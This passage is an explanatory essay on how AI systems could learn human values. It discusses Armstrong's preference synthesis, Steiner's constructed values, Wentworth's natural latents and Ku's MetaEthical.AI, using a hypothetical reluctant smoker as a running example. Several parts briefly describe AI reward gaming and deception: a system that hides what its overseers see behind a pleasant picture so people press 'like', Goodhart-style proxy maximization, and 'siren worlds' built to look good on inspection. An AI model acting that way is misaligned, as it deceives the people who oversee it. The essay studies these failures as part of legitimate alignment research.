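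The commenter is right that the danger remains. But much of the pessimism comes from how small the target is, and Steiner's target is larger. He hopes only to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". An attempt that misses one exact function may still land in that range.

Carlsmith gives a further reason to doubt that values must match exactly. If every small difference in values were fatal under extreme optimization, two well-meaning people would be disasters for each other. The same would be true of one person at two different times, since a documentary or a bout of indigestion can change someone slightly. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion and thinks many people would do far better with the future than a machine that cared only about paperclips. But he points out that the general argument applies to humans as much as to AI systems, so anyone who uses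 it needs to say which differences matter.

Losing V does make checking harder. If there were a true V, a designer could at least say what it would mean for one answer to be closer to it than another, but when there is only a range of acceptable answers, someone has to decide where the range ends.

### Armstrong's standard of adequacy

Armstrong wants U_H to be adequate, meaning safe under any reasonable defaults, rather than elegant. He thinks searching for an elegant function could be dangerous if it sacrificed real preferences for neatness.

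Using all of a person's preferences provides some protection. Suppose that combining Ruth's views about pain, autonomy and personal growth produced a case for killing everyone. Her strong preference against killing everyone would also be an input and would push the result the other way.

Armstrong finds it puzzling to ask for more protection than this. If U_H is by definition the synthesis of Ruth's preferences, it is hard to say by what standard it could be a disaster, or why that standard was not already an input. His answer is that some concerns cannot be expressed as comparisons between two situations, such as the fear of a siren world, which looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible underneath. He calls these concerns global meta-preferences and would keep a few of them outside the synthesis as checks on the finished function. He also recommends a Last Judge, Yudkowsky's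 term, from his work on extrapolated volition, for someone who inspects the result before it takes effect and can veto it. This makes most sense when the harm from an error would outweigh the benefit of getting everything right.

The checks are also normative assumptions. Armstrong warns designers to notice whether a global meta-preference is Ruth's or their own. He thinks designers may have to rely on their own, because few people have considered how a machine should combine their preferences.

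Armstrong also argues that a poor approximation of U_H would be safe enough. No real system could compute U_H in full, because its definition involves millions of answers to questions that nobody has asked. But an AI using an approximation might consider ending all meaningful contact between people, because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. Armstrong says that if we can plainly see that most people's preferences do not endorse total loneliness, a very intelligent AI will see it too and avoid the mistake. Even if the approximation differs from U_H in many formal respects, the world that scores best on it could still score highly on U_H.

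One commenter did not see how the AI's intelligence could help if the synthesis procedure was separate from the AI. Armstrong said he was assuming a good definition and asking only what happens when the AI approximates it. The commenter then asked how anyone would tell an AI to optimize what the ideal procedure would produce, and how anyone could be confident that the ideal procedure captures what people care about. Armstrong answered the first question by saying that designers would give the AI the definition, a way to connect its terms to the world, and a list of valid approximations. He answered the second by pointing to his arguments about avoiding disasters. He said both questions needed more research.

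The weak point in Armstrong's argument is that an AI can know people would hate an outcome without that knowledge affecting what it does. Steiner describes a system that learns to get people to press a "like" button, and so might put a pleasant picture over the camera they watch. It could do this while understanding what they would think of the scene behind the picture. Ruth can rely on Armstrong's argument only if the AI already aims at U_H, and only for failures that people would recognize.

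### Maximizing a proxy that one knows is a proxy

In a post about Goodhart's law, Armstrong considered whether a system could allow for its objective being only a proxy. The true values V equal the proxy U plus an unknown error D. If the system gives every possible D the same probability as its opposite, −D, the errors cancel out, and it will maximize U as though U were V.

Armstrong's point is that people who worry about Goodhart's law know more than this. In his nail factory, U counts straight pieces of metal and V counts nails. Suppose ordinary production yields 100 pieces, all of them nails, while maximizing metal yields 10,000 pieces and no nails. D, the nails minus the pieces, is 0 in ordinary production and −10,000 at the maximum. With the opposite error, the true goal would be twice the pieces minus the nails, and maximizing metal would score 20,000 against 100. Nobody who fears Goodhart's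 law has a goal like that in mind. They expect that

V(maximizing U) < V(ordinary production).

If some D satisfies this condition, its opposite does not, so the errors no longer cancel. The system then maximizes U plus the average of the errors that remain possible, and behaves differently.

A reader objected that the condition rules out very little, because it concerns a single policy and the system could choose another that makes almost as much metal and no nails. Armstrong agreed that one piece of information could not rule out much, and planned to add more. The commenter who supplied the exercise figures similarly argued that the helper could know that U leaves something out and still not know when to stop. More exercise would harm Ruth immediately if she had no idle hours, and never if her free time were unlimited.

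In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong says researchers still dispute whether properly allowing for uncertainty removes the problem. D has no definite meaning for designers who deny that V exists, but they can compute the differences between the functions they are willing to accept.

### Three functions for one smoker

Suppose designers run the synthesis on Ruth's answers three times with different defaults. The first version treats her concern for her lungs as a wish for healthy lungs of any kind, and the second treats it as a wish to keep her own body. The third gives extra weight to her wish not to crave cigarettes. Each resulting function scores leaving her alone as 0, and the figures are invented.

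| Plan | Healthy lungs | Her own body | Free of craving | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lungs, and she smokes freely | 90 | −80 | 50 | 20 | −80 |
| Nicotine gum and a daily tea break with colleagues | 15 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Hiding her lighter | −10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Leaving her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operation has the best average but scores terribly on one function. The gum has the second-best average and scores better than leaving her alone on every function.

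The average also depends on arbitrary units. If the designers double every score in the column for Ruth's own body, the comparisons within that column stay the same, but the operation's average falls to about −7 and the gum's rises to about 24. No such rescaling can make the gum worse than leaving Ruth alone, so "better than nothing on every function" is a sounder test than the average when the functions share no scale.

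This kind of caution can also make sense when there is a single correct model, although Steiner reserves it for cases without one, as with his ten models of someone's taste in food. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues assume that there is a true objective, and their system still plans cautiously. It treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings where it trained, and uses the remaining uncertainty to avoid risks in new ones. Someone who believes in true values can also have good reasons for caution, such as suspecting that the true function is missing from the list of candidates.

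Caution has drawbacks in either case. Suppose the designers add a fourth function, built from answers Ruth gave on an irritable day, that scores any interference as −5. Now only leaving her alone passes, just as giving every possible future Ruth a veto often left the AI with nothing to do. But if the AI leaves her alone, she smokes for years more, so that option is a poor choice for the zero point. A commenter on Steiner's last essay raised the more general problem that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially once AI systems are inventing new technologies.

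### What the tests miss

Together, Armstrong's and Steiner's criteria suggest four tests that designers could run on Ruth's helper without knowing V.

They could check whether different methods agree on a plan, for example by comparing functions built from her short answers, her purchases and her friends' accounts of her. This cannot detect an omission that the methods share. Suppose the helper also considers arranging for Ruth to work from home, away from the colleagues she smokes with. If no method picked up how much she values their company, this plan might score 25, 30 and 35 on the three functions, with a better average and a better worst score than anything in the table. Agreement in familiar cases is also weak evidence of agreement in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the city and end up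 far apart. In his example, utilitarians and religious believers both oppose stealing from the poor, but the extreme version of utilitarianism fills the universe with drugged rats, while the extreme version of the religious view fills it with people singing hymns inside giant gemstones.

The designers could also ask Ruth whether she endorses the plan, then ask again after she has thought about it for a month and with the arguments in a different order. If she always says yes, her answer isn't explained by haste or by the order of the arguments. Participants' high ratings of the moral graph, by contrast, came from a single session. But repeating the question would not reveal an influence that was present every time, and Ruth may not be able to judge a complicated plan at all. Steiner compares this to assessing a chess plan by Garry Kasparov, which someone can be unable to judge even if they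 know exactly what winning is. In such cases he would ask whether the process that produced the plan had respected people's meta-preferences.

A Last Judge could look for recognizable catastrophes. A judge who knew Ruth would probably see what working from home would do to her, so this test can catch omissions that the others miss. The test fails when the harm is hidden, as it was from the robot's raters, or when the outcome is designed to be attractive. Steiner would let a judge freely reject strange plans, because he denies that there is some indescribable paradise among the outcomes on which models of us disagree. He gives no proof of this, and people have sometimes come to value things that their ancestors could not have described.

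Finally, the designers could change the defaults and see whether the recommended plan still scores well. The test should compare plans rather than functions, since two very different functions can give the same actions high scores. But a procedure can easily pass with the defaults they happened to try, even if it ignores Ruth and always recommends gum.

### Correcting errors without an answer key

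Even if Ruth has no true values, independent evidence can reveal some of a learner's errors. If it predicts she will come to the tea break and she stays at her desk, it was wrong. If its function ignores a preference she holds strongly and consistently, she can say so.

A learner with a bad model may miss such errors, because it can interpret each of Ruth's complaints as a withdrawal symptom and count it as confirmation of its model. Steiner points out that a learner with a good model would also find that people reacted as expected, so a learner's confidence cannot show whether its model is good. To find out, somebody has to compare the model with a different one, or listen to Ruth without using the learner's interpretation.

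Armstrong thinks a definition of U_H helps to correct other methods. Researchers know that people lie about their preferences, make irrational choices and drift when they think for too long, and they tend to add a patch for each problem they find. They may still miss some problems. A definition gives the reason for each patch. For example, a lie is a gap between what Ruth says and what her mental model contains. A system that understands the reason can recognize similar gaps that its designers never listed.

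The definition cannot be used to find its own errors, and it includes most of the designers' defaults. It works like a map projection. No flat map is the correct one, but a map that puts Paris in Spain is wrong on every projection, and cartographers can fix it. Greenland's size depends on the projection, so people can only argue about which projection suits their purpose. An island that no surveyor has visited is missing from every map, and finding it requires someone to go and look.

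Designers who revise a default after Ruth objects therefore cannot claim to have moved closer to her true values. They can show that the new version removes a conflict she pointed to, and check that it has not created a worse one. Because another objection is always possible, they have strong reason to keep the old versions and avoid actions that a later version could not undo.

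## The hope that human values are objective patterns

Armstrong and Steiner think that facts about a person narrow down her values and leave designers to choose the rest. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, hopes that facts can determine much more. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference a short distance away, that a small summary captures the part that does, and that many different learners would arrive at the same summary. A child, a neural network and an alien could all end up with a concept of trees, because studying one tree helps to predict the next.

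If this is right, and if human values are about things that such summaries describe, a capable AI system will already have the concepts it needs to understand what Ruth wants. Its designers will only have to find those concepts. This idea is the strongest rival to the view that values are constructed, because it gives a reason to expect a single answer instead of assuming one.

### Caring about things nobody can see

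Ruth wants her daughter to be happy after leaving home. If the daughter sounded cheerful on the phone but was secretly miserable, Ruth would not have what she wants, though she might never find out. In the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that most human values are like this. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, meaning things a mind infers from what it sees and hears. A person's utility function takes latent variables as inputs and depends on their real state, not on her estimate of them.

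This makes it hard to learn values by asking. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but none of the pictures shows it, so he ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When a picture does include a news report of mass graves, he ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking him to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because he can't foresee their effects, and some actions may involve concepts he doesn't have, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering.

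Another difficulty is that latent variables belong to a particular model of the world. Suppose someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts her model will predict badly, but a better model may have nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model. In 2020 he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Armstrong had earlier run into much the same difficulty when he asked what a thought about being rich refers to.

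A reviewer of the essay pointed out that people revise their models as they learn, so a person's utility function should apply to every world she considers possible, not only the one she currently believes in. Some of her values could then survive the discovery that this belief was wrong. Someone still has to specify how they survive, and there may be several ways to do that for the woman who cares about ghosts.

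### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a test for concepts that any other model of the same observations must contain. In one of their examples, Carol has a coin of unknown bias. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Call the two batches X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Carol knows Λ, neither batch gives her any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
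- **Redundancy:** she can work out Λ from either batch alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits.

Both conditions can hold approximately, with a small error ε. Three possible summaries of the coin show why a natural latent needs both.

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The complete record of the first batch | Yes | No, because the second batch doesn't reveal the order of the flips in the first |
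| The side that came up more often | No, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time both favour heads | Nearly |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly, because each batch shows the bias to within about 0.03 |

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for the middle row. If Carol starts out thinking every bias is equally likely, she has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side will win the first batch. After seeing only the second batch, she has 0.058 bits left on average, mostly because of coins that are almost fair.

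The temperature of a gas is another example of a natural latent. It can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once an observer knows it, she can learn nothing about a distant portion from the details of this one. But many pairs of observations don't have even an approximate natural latent. An exact one exists only if both observations completely determine some shared quantity and are otherwise unrelated.

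### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each build a model of Carol's coin. The models make the same predictions about the two batches but may use different concepts. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable can be calculated from Bob's, whatever variable Bob has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's variable is natural, each batch reveals it, so it is something the batches have in common. Bob's variable must account for everything the batches have in common, so it must contain Alice's. This guarantee also requires each batch to reveal Alice's variable. Bob might have chosen the complete record of the first batch as his variable, since it trivially meets the mediation condition. His variable would then contain Alice's only if the first batch reveals hers. He might equally have chosen the record of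 the second batch, so that batch must reveal it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result allows for small errors. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side usually wins.

The theorem assumes that both agents reason by probability, agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and use variables that fully explain the connection between the parts. A person and a much more capable AI will often make different predictions, although the theorem requires them to agree only about the two parts. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob's variable might contain Alice's in a form that nobody can find, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to do the hard work of matching words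 to variables. They give only informal reasons why different minds would use natural latents, such as that a system with limited capacity tends to keep the smallest summary that still lets it predict.

To apply the theorem to Ruth, let X₁ be everything she says and does in spring, and X₂ the same for autumn. Suppose three facts form a natural latent over X₁ and X₂: the strength of her craving, the strength of her concern for her health, and her wish not to have the craving. Any rival model that explains the similarities between her behavior in spring and autumn must then contain all three facts. This is a substantial result, and a stronger one than Steiner's account provides.

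But two methods of combining these three facts can still give opposite verdicts on whether Ruth should smoke. Anyone who can work out the facts from either season can also calculate both verdicts from them, so both translate equally well into Bob's model. Translatability therefore does not single out one verdict as Ruth's real preference.

### Whether neural networks agree

Wentworth and Lorell consider it well established that minds converge in practice. Children learn a new word from a few examples, which suggests that they had already picked out its likely meanings. Researchers find representations of familiar human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. Merging is weaker evidence than it sounds, because engineers usually merge networks adapted from a common original.

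The best-known evidence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks organized images more similarly. They also tested whether pictures that an image model placed close together had captions that a language model placed close together. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

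Later work supports a more limited claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues translated one text model's numerical representations into another's without using any matched examples. The translations had a similarity of up to about 0.92 to the real representations, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence of shared structure, but all the models had learned from human writing, so the structure may come from the way people had already categorised the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although different networks still tended to place the same items near each other.

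Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to Wentworth's concern in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them well, then trained it a little more to predict the forces between the bodies. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the information may have been somewhere in the network, but it shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a learner uses the concept a physicist would look for. Gravity is a much easier case than Ruth, because physicists know the right answer and can check the network against it.

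### Reward as evidence about values

A concept of trees refers to trees, but it is less obvious what a concept of Ruth's values refers to. Wentworth and Lorell answered this in their 2024 essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television that shows a strange computer-generated object, which they call a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the television, but viewers can recognize it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that what the screen shows can be described briefly as many views of one object.

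Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are real in the same sense, with the stream of reward signals in her brain in place of the screen. Her values exist exactly to the extent that a single consistent valuation gives a short description of those signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, and that a sceptic about values would be entirely correct if reward signals turned out not to compress in this way. Steiner's test for competent preferences also counts the bits that a description saves, but he applies it to behaviour.

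The account distinguishes changes in values from changes in beliefs about values. Pregnancy can alter someone's reward signals for years, so the shortest description of those signals uses one set of values before the pregnancy and another after. But someone who thinks he wants power may find that stepping on other people disgusts him, and realize that it always would have. His values have stayed the same, and he has learned something about them.

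Reward signals can have causes other than value, so low reward is not always evidence of low value. Lorell gives the example of eating escamoles, which are ant larvae. A built-in aversion to ants in the mouth may explain the unpleasant signal without implying that the person doesn't value the dish, just as a sprinkler explains a wet pavement without rain. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to half of a television screen turning blue. Viewers conclude that the television is faulty, and someone who feels the rush concludes that the drug is interfering with her reward signals.

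Ruth's cigarettes are a difficult case for this comparison. Suppose each cigarette reliably adds 3 to her reward. We could say that she values cigarettes at 3, or that nicotine interferes with her reward signals by adding 3. Both descriptions predict the same signals and are about equally long, so compression doesn't favour either. A blue screen is a fault because the manufacturer meant the television to show a picture, but Wentworth and Lorell can't appeal to a manufacturer here. When a commenter asked who the author of human values was, the reply was that if evolution "intended" one thing and wrote another into the reward stream, a person's values are what it wrote. Wentworth and Lorell could define a fault as anything that breaks the pattern in the other signals, but after years of daily smoking, cigarettes are part of Ruth's pattern.

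Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, raised a related objection in the comments. Some people say that a drug is awesome and they want more of it, while others say that it has hijacked their brain. He thinks the difference is whether the idea of themselves taking the drug feels good or bad, which may depend on social approval. If he is right, Ruth's judgment that nicotine is an intruder is another of her preferences, not a discovery about which signals are faulty. A commenter on *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* similarly described a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids it, and thought the sadist's value was the refusal, not the enjoyment.

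Another reader asked about someone who loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably use her old values to choose the settings, so values seem to be more than a pattern in the signals. The reply compared her to an engineer who restores a lost database from a temporary copy. The database is still the normal source of truth, even if it has to be restored from the copy once. The comparison fits a repair, but people also train themselves to enjoy exercise or to stop enjoying cigarettes, and in those ordinary cases they treat their reward signals as something to correct.

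Wentworth and Lorell therefore rely on two normative assumptions: that the reward stream is the right place to look for human values, and that some signals in it are faults. The first assumption may be a good one, but no measurement of the brain could establish it.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, made a more explicit attempt to define people's values from facts about their brains. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) presents her proposal, MetaEthical.AI, as a computer program. The program is meant to turn a philosophical question into a precise one. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it, so nobody can run it on a real person. Ku reported at the time that about 42% of its procedures had automated tests.

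The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. An algorithm qualifies only if translating a brain state into beliefs and preferences and then applying the algorithm gives the same decision as letting the brain run and translating the result. The program favors qualifying algorithms that compress the brain's workings well and support a charitable interpretation of the person, as someone with coherent beliefs who acts sensibly on her goals. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* adds that the algorithm should explain as much of the brain as possible.

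The program then simulates every way the person might continue. It gives more weight to likely continuations, to those that better satisfy her own standards for deciding what to value, and to those in which she remains recognizably the same agent. Finally, it combines the results for different people with a social welfare function.

Ku's program and Armstrong's synthesis would probably treat Ruth differently. Armstrong weighs her craving against her other preferences, so it can outweigh them. In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku says that conscious desires count for little unless the person endorses them by the standards she uses in reflection. She also thinks her method improves on Christiano's proposal to let a modelled person reflect for centuries, because his simulation would include the person's biases along with her reasoning.

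The program uses the brain's structure, so the theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences doesn't apply to it, but it still needs normative assumptions. One is charity, which rules out interpretations on which Ruth constantly acts against her goals. Another is that higher-order standards have authority over cravings. A reader asked how the program would distinguish a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. The rule is clear, but someone who trusts her feelings more than her principles could reasonably reject it.

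The last stage has similar problems. A reader noticed that the program ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to change this. The reader added that the result would shift if everyone began to treat two outcomes as the same, so it depends on how the model divides up the world.

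Another commenter questioned the first stage, in which Ku attributes beliefs and desires to a brain because they explain its behaviour better than sensations alone would. The commenter asked for whom the explanation was better, since a perfect predictor would have no use for desires. Ku had already replied to a related worry that a physical state counts as a desire when it plays the right role. This is a respectable position in the philosophy of mind and may well establish that Ruth has desires, but it doesn't show which charitable interpretation of a reluctant smoker is correct.

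### Several shared concepts of what Ruth wants

Suppose the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely right, and an AI shares every ordinary human concept. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* lists some of the things that the phrase can refer to, including a speaker's own preferences, the preferences most people share, those they would have after reflection, and moral goodness. An AI could understand all of these perfectly and still need someone to tell it which to pursue. For one person, the choice might look like this:

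| Concept the AI could aim at | What it would do for Ruth |
|---|---|
| What she chooses | Buy her cigarettes |
| What she says she wants | Help her stop |
| What she would approve of when shown a plan | Find plans that look good to her, whether or not they are |
| What she would endorse after reflection | Whatever follows from the kind of reflection the designers pick |

Better concepts would make each row more precise without removing any. Abram Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* (2021) also concludes that after matching an AI's concepts to human ones, designers would still face the problem of telling it to "do what we would want you to do".

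In *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* (2025), Wentworth writes that he keeps the phrase "human values" vague on purpose. He does so partly because newcomers otherwise argue about which values an AI should have, when he thinks the central problem is how to point a mind at anything at all. He also uses the phrase as a placeholder for something he can't yet define, and he grants that Byrnes has fairly compelling arguments against his current account. A placeholder can name something real, as "water" did before people knew its chemistry. But chemists found that nearly all samples of water had the same composition, and no comparable finding shows that the four rows of the table have a common core.

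In the comments on the 2020 essay, Steiner argued that Wentworth had made the problem harder than it is by assuming one true set of values, since the most we can ask of an AI is to model people well and satisfy the values in the model. Wentworth found this puzzling. He replied that people use many levels of description, but that this doesn't give them several different models of the world, and that picking one set of values arbitrarily would be wrong.

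Steiner replied that he meant the descriptions observers apply to people, not the ones people use themselves. He compared values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the true rational approximation, because the best choice depends on how someone weighs simplicity against accuracy. He thought values involve vastly more such tradeoffs.

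Wentworth conceded that a person's values probably leave some options unranked, but said that the pointers problem would remain. He described a robot he had programmed with a utility function. An observer might attribute different goals to its circuits, code or subsystems, but when Wentworth talks about the utility function he wrote, everyone knows which one he means.

Wentworth's example shows that a system can have many descriptions and still have one definite goal. It works because the robot's programmer put the goal in a particular place and can say where it is. Nobody wrote Ruth's values, and people who know her well disagree about which of her wants are really hers. To extend the argument to her, Wentworth would need to show that something in her brain plays the same role as the programmer's utility function. His best candidate so far is the reward stream.

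In another discussion, a commenter suggested that evolution could fill the gap, since knowing how humans evolved reveals a lot about what they probably want. Steiner answered that this knowledge helps only someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want. He gave the example of his own driving, which is a mistake caused by a poor feel for statistics if his goal is to survive, but may be sensible if his goal is more complicated. Both descriptions are consistent with everything biologists know about how humans evolved.

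The commenter also argued that without a fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. Steiner can answer that some outcomes are bad according to every reasonable model of a person, so an AI can still fail by causing them. That answer is compatible with much of Wentworth's hypothesis, because he expects to find patterns that every reasonable model contains. Ruth's fear of illness and her affection for her daughter may well be among them. Steiner and Wentworth disagree about cases like her craving, where the models may contain all the same facts and still differ about what would be good for her.
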